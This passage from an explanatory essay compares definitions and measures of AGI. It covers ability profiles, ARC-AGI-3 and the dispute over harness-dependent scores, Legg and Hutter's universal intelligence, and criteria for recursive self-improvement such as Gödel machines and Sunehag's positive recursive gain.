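| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
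| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored lowest on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain information from recent experience. GPT-5 scored zero for remembering, after a delay, who someone was, what happened in a story or what was on a shopping list. This ability accounts for 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacks. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics. A later model that proved new theorems would also get 10, because the scale goes no higher than the level of an educated adult.

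The scoring relies on human judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they deliberately don't tie the definition to a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and different graders may reach different totals. The lack of fixed questions makes the definition harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, but it also reduces some of the agreement that an operational definition is supposed to produce, especially since many subtests are worth only one or two points.

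The human standard is not entirely clear. Hendrycks and colleagues set it at abilities that educated individuals often have, not their combined knowledge. But they also say that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a degree. A typical graduate might therefore score well below the level set for AGI.

The published scores are now old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when run in a harness (software that gives a model tools and a way to keep notes), but doubted that it would reach full marks in every ability. This is an informed guess, and it doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

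### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticise *A Definition of AGI* and other efforts for covering too little of human thought and lacking solid comparisons with people. Their own framework, also from Google DeepMind, has ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the others.

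The two lists of ten differ considerably, although both come from research on people. Speed is worth a tenth of the total in *A Definition of AGI*, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. General knowledge is a separate ability in the older list but part of memory in the newer one. On the older list, GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The newer list would spread those strengths over several faculties and mix them with weaknesses, so the model's results could look quite different.

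Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to machines and to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. The people would be adults with at least an upper secondary education, representative of the population. If a machine beats 620 people out of 1,000 on a faculty, it stands at the 62nd percentile. A score below the human median on any faculty is a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on everything tested.

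Being above the median on all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being better than the average person. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it (one half to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but still well below half. Burnell and colleagues give a necessary condition for AGI, since they say that a system that lags behind people on any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They do not name a profile that would be sufficient.

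Nobody can yet draw a full profile because some of the tests don't exist, and the three profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) add executive functions in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google's announcement of the framework, which brings the gaps to half of the ten faculties. They also launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five. The contest produced several, including two benchmarks that zxsimon entered with a partner. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes how they won the prize for executive functions. A winning test still needs results from a large sample of people before it can place a machine on a percentile scale.

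The frameworks also differ on what counts as having a memory. Many systems handle long tasks by keeping everything in their context window, the text a model can take in at once, or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of general ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, only on how well it keeps track of information over time. On their view, an assistant that writes notes and rereads them the next day remembers. This seems more consistent for anyone who judges systems by their capabilities and ignores their processes. The practical objection in *A Definition of AGI* is that long contexts require a lot of computation and break down when a task runs for days or weeks. A tester can check for this breakdown by waiting longer before testing recall.

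Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testing whole systems makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, in the organisers' standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

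### How the scores are combined

Suppose two systems take tests of ten abilities, each scored out of 100. The first, Even, scores 63 on every test. The second, Uneven, scores 70 on nine abilities and 0 on long-term memory. The last column of the table shows what happens if Uneven's memory score rises to 10.

| Rule | Even | Uneven | Uneven with 10 for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63 | 63 | 64 |
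| Geometric mean | 63 | 0 | 58 |
| Harmonic mean | 63 | 0 | 44 |
| Minimum | 63 | 0 | 10 |
| At least 60 on every ability | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| At least 65 on nine abilities out of ten | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The two systems have the same mean score. Even does better under the minimum and the rule that requires 60 on every ability, while Uneven does better under the rule that requires 65 on nine of the ten abilities. Each of these rules resembles one in a published framework. *A Definition of AGI* uses the mean. *Levels of AGI* requires a certain standard on "most" tasks, which is similar to the nine-out-of-ten rule. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, takes a system's worst result in each family, and grants a level only if every one of these results clears the threshold for its family.

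Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the mean because it lets a brilliant result in one ability hide a complete failure in another. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores), and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati takes the mean of the results over every p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5 from 58 to 24 per cent, though Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5's original total as 57.

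The exact figure of 24 per cent deserves little trust because it depends on how Fourati handles zeros. The geometric and harmonic means of any list that contains a zero are themselves zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which can stand for the least competence a test could detect. With one zero among ten scores, making that number a hundred times larger multiplies the geometric mean by the tenth root of 100, or about 1.6. This would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to 25 per cent. Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is close to the 10 and 18 per cent that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract puzzles, but the resemblance proves little because one is a percentage of an educated adult's abilities and the other is a percentage of puzzles solved.

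Fourati's general argument is more convincing than the number. Reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on lasting memory, so a severe weakness in one ability can hold back the others. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, and compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

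Strict rules can also give absurd results. Under the minimum rule, a blind lawyer who scored close to zero on visual processing would score close to zero overall, despite clearly having general intelligence. Blind people do most mental work without sight, but someone who forgets each day's events overnight can't easily run a month-long project. A threshold therefore makes sense only for abilities that nothing else can replace, and which abilities those are depends on the work and the tools available.

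### Equal weights and leaked questions

Nothing in the psychology of intelligence requires giving each ability 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 74 per cent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together counted for 60 per cent of the total instead of 30, and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally. It would score about 46 per cent if those three counted for only 10 per cent. Because the total depends so much on the weights, a headline such as "AI is 57 per cent of the way to AGI" means very little.

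Some conclusions hold for any choice of weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead. A system with full marks on every ability scores 100 whatever the weights are. The choice of weights is a problem only when scoring systems that fall short of full marks, or when comparing systems that are each better at different abilities.

Training on the test questions can inflate these scores. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes do this. They advise testers to rephrase questions or write new ones of the same type, and they don't treat success on any particular dataset as proof that a system can do the task. Burnell and colleagues prefer private tests that developers never see, with an independent body to check both the tests and the results. Private tests protect better against training on the questions, but the public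 has to trust the independent body.

### Whether human abilities are the right measure for machines

A reader who commented on Todd's article objected that measuring AI against human ability requires an arbitrary choice of how much time and which tools to give people. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and far more again with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues' plan answers much of this objection because people and machines would work under the same conditions, but the choice of conditions could still affect whether people or machines do better.

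Machines also have abilities that people lack. A language model takes in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some systems perceive their surroundings with laser sensors. Burnell and colleagues expect future versions of their list to include such abilities, and they think some features of human thought will probably turn out not to matter for machines. For now, they ask that a machine understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Hendrycks and colleagues defend using people as the standard because people are the only example of general intelligence we have. Todd adds that the comparison matters in practice because an AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool, while one that can do almost everything people can do could act more like an addition to the workforce.

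The hardest question is whether a theory of how human abilities fit together applies to machines. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without drawing on the science of human intelligence testing. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, and their co-author Kevin McGrew specialises in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. But the theory is based on patterns among people, and people who are strong in one ability are usually strong in the others. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which is not how healthy people differ from one another.

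Hendrycks and colleagues offer only a partial reply. They cite studies that found that many AI abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in training. These correlations suggest that machines may also have something like a general factor, but not that their abilities divide into the same ten groups. Morris and colleagues, more cautiously, want researchers to check whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine before using it. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

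The ability lists can work as checklists for a system with full marks, even if the human theory doesn't fit machines. Such a system would have every ability on the list at the level of an educated adult, however those abilities were related inside it. Todd suspects that even 100 per cent would not be enough for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to test. To predict what a system at 57 per cent can do outside the test, we also need to know which of its abilities go together, and the human pattern is an unreliable guide to that.

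## Defining strong AI by how fast it learns

A profile of abilities shows what a system can do when tested. A system that learns quickly can have the same profile as one that has practised every task beforehand, and the difference appears only when the tasks change. Some researchers therefore define intelligence as success at unfamiliar tasks. They consider existing skills weak evidence of intelligence, because practice can produce them too.

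### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a measure that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots alike. IQ was unsuitable because it only places a person relative to other people, and the performance of machines varies enormously and changes as technology advances. They also could not rely on instructions, because many machines would not understand them. Instead, they borrowed the method people use with animals, rewarding the right behaviour. They acknowledged the drawback that an agent that receives little reward may be bad at the task, or may not have found out what the task is.

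In their scheme an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
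- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum of the weighted rewards.

The weights apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point to Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people continue a sequence of shapes and the correct answer follows the simplest pattern that fits.

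Suppose there are only three environments, each with a left and a right button. One agent, Lefty, always presses left. The other, Learner, tries both buttons and then follows whatever pattern has earned rewards.

| Environment | K | Weight | Lefty's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Right always pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The paying button alternates | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

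Lefty scores 1/4 × 1.0 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/16 × 0.5, or about 0.28. Learner scores about 0.39. Learner loses a little reward in each environment while finding out which actions are rewarded, but it does well in all three.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but that alone would be manageable because very complex environments carry almost no weight. Finding K, the length of the shortest program for an environment, is a worse problem. To show that the shortest program has 100 bits, a tester has to rule out every shorter one. Some of those keep running without producing anything, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. A tester who finds a 100-bit program therefore knows that K is at most 100, but may never know whether it is less. For related reasons, Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which would get the highest possible score,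 cannot run on any real computer.

K also depends on the "reference machine", which is roughly the programming language used. A task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so the values of K on two machines never differ by more than the length of a translator. Even so, the effect can be large, because a 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of 2^100.

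If a different reference machine made the three programs in the example 1, 6 and 5 bits long, the weights would become 1/2, 1/64 and 1/32. Lefty would then score about 0.52 and Learner 0.49, so the agent that never learns would score higher, although neither agent has changed. Anyone can design a machine on which their favourite environment has a one-bit program and so gets a weight of 1/2. A defender who insists on a natural reference machine has to explain what makes a machine natural.

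José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to turn the idea into a usable test in 2010. They replaced K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. The AGI Society describes their Anytime Universal Intelligence Test as a series of automatically generated interactive environments, designed for agents of very different levels and speeds. Testers still have to choose a machine or language for generating the environments.

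### Skill gained per unit of experience

Legg and Hutter's formula does not adjust an agent's score for what it knew at the start, so a program with built-in answers for the simplest million environments would score well without learning anything. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before. If two people reach the same standard at a card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure, unless that player already knew a very similar game.

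Chollet's full formula also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant instead of measuring them. Solving the puzzles takes only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

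*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. This shows that some people can solve each task, not how well the average person scores. If ten people tried each task and only two solved it, the average score would be 20 per cent even though every task had been solved.

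AI systems now score close to the maximum on both versions. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Cheap systems have improved too. In the foundation's yearly contest for programs that run offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

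### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions. It has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and then plan a way to win. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) reports that 25 games are public, the organisers use 55 "semi-private" ones for their own evaluations, and they keep 55 private for the contest.

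The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists several resources that an efficient learner might save, including data, time, computation and risk, and reduces them all to the number of actions taken. An AI beats the test if it needs no more actions than people do in games it has not seen before.

The human figures come from 458 people, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. None of them had seen the games before, and the organisers did not select them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values when the number of players is even. If four people finish a level in 10, 20, 30 and 40 actions, the baseline is 30. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the marks for that level, because the scoring squares the ratio of the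 baseline to the agent's actions. The Decoder reported that, at launch, an agent could not earn more than full marks by being faster than people.

A forum user called momom2 objected that this scoring guarantees high marks for people and penalises any AI that does worse. The objection is partly right. In the example, the slowest player would score only 56 per cent on that level, and people who gave up do not affect the baseline, so 100 per cent is not a typical person's score. But the squaring cannot explain AI's low early scores, because an agent that finished every level with five times the human number of actions would still score 4 per cent. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7, both leading models, so they must have failed to finish most levels.

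### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Four months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. Across the six settings for how hard the model reasons, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, but all were above 96 per cent with the adapter.

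At its highest setting and with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

The argument over harnesses had begun in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so poorly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed this to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The Decoder gives the score with that harness as 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires the same set-up for everyone. When Astra came out, The Next Web ran the sceptical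 headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust special harnesses. Engineers can build their own understanding of a game into the software, in which case the score partly measures that understanding. Opus 4.6 once scored 97.1 per cent on a single known game with a hand-built harness, when no leading model reached 1 per cent on the whole test. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no information about any game and only lets the model remember what it was thinking. The human players could also remember their thinking, and nobody has tested how well people would do if they lost their train of thought after every move and had only their notes.

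The 99.9 per cent score is therefore the better evidence on whether a system that customers can use learns these games as efficiently as people do. The 62.7 per cent score measures, more narrowly, how well the model copes when it can keep only what it writes down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too, and now publishes both figures. It treats a third arrangement, in which Astra could write and run code, as a test of the model plus its tools. Astra built a maze solver and a program that predicted guards' movements, which the human players could not do.

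### Later results

By early December several other models had scored close to full marks. In the table, the standard score for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize, and those for the three newer models come from Faisal. ARC Prize does not state in its results table which harness produced the figures, but the figures for the OpenAI and Google models match those models' adapter scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's results table |
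|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are almost level in the right-hand column and 31 points apart in the other. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only its own notes, so the gap probably reflects, at least in part, how well each model writes notes for itself.

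A small model can also score well when it runs inside elaborate software. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry for the offline contest that ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.6 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The agents tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, so the agents learned each game only through their files and the text in their context window. The old worry about engineers does apply here, because people designed this routine for exactly this kind of game. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design choices rather than to any single one.

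### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it stated that full marks would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. Under its definition, matching people on these games is necessary for AGI, because people can learn them. But it is far from sufficient, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and much of what people learn to do has neither.

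The result also depends on which resource the test counts. ARC Prize does not count reasoning steps or other internal operations as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human player received about $13 for each game attempted, before bonuses. Most of the human fee pays for the person's time, and ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra is therefore more efficient than people in moves but much less efficient in money or energy.

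Prior knowledge is harder still to account for. A model may have been trained on thousands of grid games, and a person who has played video games also starts with an advantage. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising them, but nobody knows how much of its success comes from having seen similar ones. This matters under Chollet's definition because skill from previous practice should count for less.

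ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) keeps the emphasis on learning but drops the word "general". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author. The paper defines superhuman adaptable intelligence as intelligence that can learn to outdo people at "anything important that we can do" and to fill gaps where people have no ability at all. A system that knows no accountancy today but could surpass accountants after a short period of training would meet this definition, though it would fail a test of its current abilities.

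They argue that humans seem general only to themselves. Evolution fitted humans to tasks that mattered for survival, and they cannot see how much lies outside that range. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player in history but loses to programs that are easy to write. They conclude that he is bad at chess by any standard except the human one.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected in 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both claims can be true. A person with unlimited paper and patience could follow any program by hand, but we can infer very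 little from that about what the person could learn in a few days.

Goldfeder and colleagues require a useful definition to be feasible, consistent with its own wording and possible to assess, and they find that the existing ones fail. They reject Chollet's as inconsistent because Chollet concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. This objection concerns the wording, since Chollet's measure, the efficiency of learning, is close to their own. They reject Legg and Hutter's as not feasible because no finite system can be good in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

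They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats another on average if all possible problems are weighted equally. But Legg and Hutter's average gives more weight to simple environments, so some agents can do better than others.

Their own definition has trouble meeting the requirement that people be able to assess it. They fault the wording of OpenAI's charter because testers would have to compare AI with people on an ever-growing set of tasks. But "anything important" in their definition covers no fewer tasks, and somebody has to decide what is important. Speed of adaptation can be measured clearly on any one task, but they do not say how fast is fast enough. The definition is a reasonable direction for research, but it would not settle whether a particular machine qualifies.

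### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, takes the difficulty of choosing tasks further and argues that no system is general in itself. Calling an agent an AGI has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance and what resources the agent may use. Without these, Majumdar concludes, such claims are "not false but undefined".

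In the simplest version, an agent's generality is its average score on tasks drawn at random. Suppose an agent scores 1.0 on office tasks and 0.2 on household repairs. Its average is 0.92 if nine in ten tasks are office work, but 0.6 if only half are. Legg and Hutter's weights have the same effect as these frequencies, so an agent's score on their measure changes when the reference machine changes. People's scores also depend on the choice of tasks. Majumdar points out that people fail at large sums that any computer can do, and succeed at conversation partly because they grew up with it.

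Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from qualifying as an AGI, if they lead to a "cliff set" of tasks on which its performance collapses. How alarming this is depends on how the change is measured, and Majumdar uses two measures. One is, in effect, the share of tasks swapped for others. If scores run from 0 to 1, swapping 1 per cent of the tasks can lower the average by at most 0.01, so an agent that averages 0.97 against a pass mark of 0.95 still passes. By this measure, a tiny change can reverse a verdict on the average only when the agent is already close to the pass mark. The other measure is how similar the new tasks are to the old ones. Slightly rewording every question is a small change by this measure, but a brittle system might then fail them all, so testers can use rewording to look for this weakness.

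Majumdar argues that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is an AGI, even once everyone has agreed on the tasks. The argument resembles Rice's theorem, which holds that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar applies the same limit to an agent that tries to certify itself as an AGI, and infers that a plan for repeated self-improvement makes no sense if it relies on the system proving its own generality at each step.

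The proof assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, and that the certifier uses only those descriptions and limited records of the agent at work. The certifier must never be wrong and must always reach an answer. Its resources must also be limited, because Majumdar notes that the question would otherwise be trivial. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, a certifier with enough resources could run the agent on all of them.

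Practical tests are not designed to meet this standard. A tester wants to know about one system, not every possible one, and will accept a small risk of error. If a system fails at least one task in a hundred, it has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 randomly drawn tasks in a row. Passing all 300 is good evidence that the system's failure rate is below 1 per cent, and no theorem about certifying all agents weakens that evidence. Drawing the 300 tasks at random is the hard part. ARC Prize can hold back unseen games of the kind it wants to test, but nobody has a list of all the tasks in an economy to sample from, and some of next year's tasks do not exist yet.

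## Defining strong AI by self-improvement

A system that learns one game quickly may not learn the next one any faster, because playing has not changed how it learns. Computer scientists have long hoped for a machine that could change how it learns, and many expected this to be an easier route to strong AI than building every ability by hand. However, self-improvement is not yet a definition of strong AI, because a machine might improve its own learning to some extent without becoming strong AI.

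Self-improvement means that an AI system raises a measured ability by changing, or helping to change, itself or its successor. It is recursive if, over several rounds, each gain makes further gains easier. To apply these definitions, a tester has to decide which parts belong to the system and what "easier" means.

### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three grades of self-changing software. Modification alters the code without making it better at anything. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to evade virus scanners. Improvement raises performance but keeps the basic method. A genetic algorithm does this by trying many settings of a program, keeping the best and varying them again, and its gains tend to become smaller and rarer. Recursive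 improvement can replace the method itself repeatedly, and each new version has to be better than the original at improving later versions.

Buying more memory makes almost any program faster, but Yampolskiy does not count it as recursive improvement, because the program gets no better at improving itself. Designing a faster kind of memory could count.

Yampolskiy also expects a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns, with improvements that grow over time. This is a much stronger requirement than getting better at learning. A student who learns how to study has become a better learner, even if the courses get harder so quickly that the student's progress slows.

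A change to a system with many abilities may make it better at mathematics but worse at translation, so it can be unclear whether the change is an improvement. Yampolskiy suggests using IQ tests designed for machines, but the result would still depend on how the tests weight each ability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already distinguished between the upper two grades. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he defined recursive self-improvement as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, and not just its performance at tasks. A chess program that gets stronger every night through a fixed training routine is not improving recursively, because the routine itself does not improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang place virtually all current self-improving language models in Yampolskiy's middle grade and conclude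 that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a revision to the part of a system that does the improving contributes to recursion only if the system keeps the revision and uses it to produce later successors.

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a program that would start recursive self-improvement. It might begin below human intelligence, but it would have access to its own code and a design that makes rewriting easy. The Alignment Forum's article *recursive self improvement* holds that any sufficiently intelligent AI could improve itself, but that a seed AI would gain intelligence mainly in this way. Because the term describes a program's design, a seed AI that stalled after a few rewrites would still be a seed AI, and the label is no evidence of ability.

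### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The program starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are starting assumptions about the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and the goal. The goal is typically to maximise the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

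u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here u is the machine's utility, r(t) is the reward at the present time step, T is the last step, and E stands for the expected value given what the axioms say about the environment. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite together with an attempted proof.
2. It checks whether the proof shows that switching to the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
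3. If so, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher. If not, the search goes on.

If the machine leaves its program as it is, it continues to search, so that option already includes every better rewrite it might find later. A successful proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck by accepting a small gain that rules out a larger one.

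This guarantee holds only if the axioms are accurate. If the designers described the environment wrongly, the machine could prove that a harmful change is beneficial. Schmidhuber names a different limit, based on Gödel's own work. Any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some helpful rewrites. A real machine also has limited time and memory, so it must ignore improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

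A Gödel machine can adopt any rewrite that it proves will earn more reward, even if the rewrite leaves it no better at finding the next one. It could therefore improve itself several times without meeting Yudkowsky's requirement of recursion, and if it found no proofs, it would never change.

### When each gain takes less work

A criterion from October 2026 relies on measuring work instead of proving benefit. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, says that a round of improvement shows "positive recursive gain" if two conditions hold:

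- The system helps to produce its successor, so that changing part of the system would change how the successor comes about.
- The successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and information.

Sunehag uses "recursive improvement" to mean that such gains continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next. The rules for measuring gains and work must stay the same throughout.

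Suppose two families of systems, North and South, both gain five points on a test with each generation.

| Generation | Score | Work North needs for the next five points | Work South needs for the next five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 2 | 45 | 80 hours | 120 hours |
| 3 | 50 | 70 hours | 150 hours |

Both families improve themselves, but only North does so recursively. Each generation has to improve on its own score. The second generation could presumably produce another system that scores 45 easily, but this would not show that it had become better at making progress.

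The number of steps needed to make the same gain cannot keep falling forever. If the first gain took 100 steps and work is counted in whole steps, that number can fall at most 99 times. After that, a family can keep making recursive gains only if the gains get larger or the conditions change.

The criterion depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". On a test scored out of 100, going from 40 to 45 may be much easier than going from 90 to 95, and no gain is possible beyond 100. Sunehag insists on one fixed rule for judging gains but lets the tester choose it. The criterion is still closer to an operational definition than its predecessors, because a tester who has chosen a rule knows what to measure.

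### What the "self" is

People who agree on what happened can still disagree about whether a system improved itself, because they draw its boundary in different places. On the narrowest view, the system is one program that edits its own code. Yampolskiy points out that if recursive improvement replaces most of the code in each generation, it is hard to say what the "self" is. He suggests speaking instead of "recursive source-code improvement", in which a system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

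A wider definition of self-improvement includes a model helping to build its successor. A language model can write code and prepare data for training the next model, even though the next model will have newly trained weights (the numbers that a neural network learns). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement this way, as AI that helps with its own research and development. A footnote explains that "self" is purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself. The old and new models do not need to share an identity.

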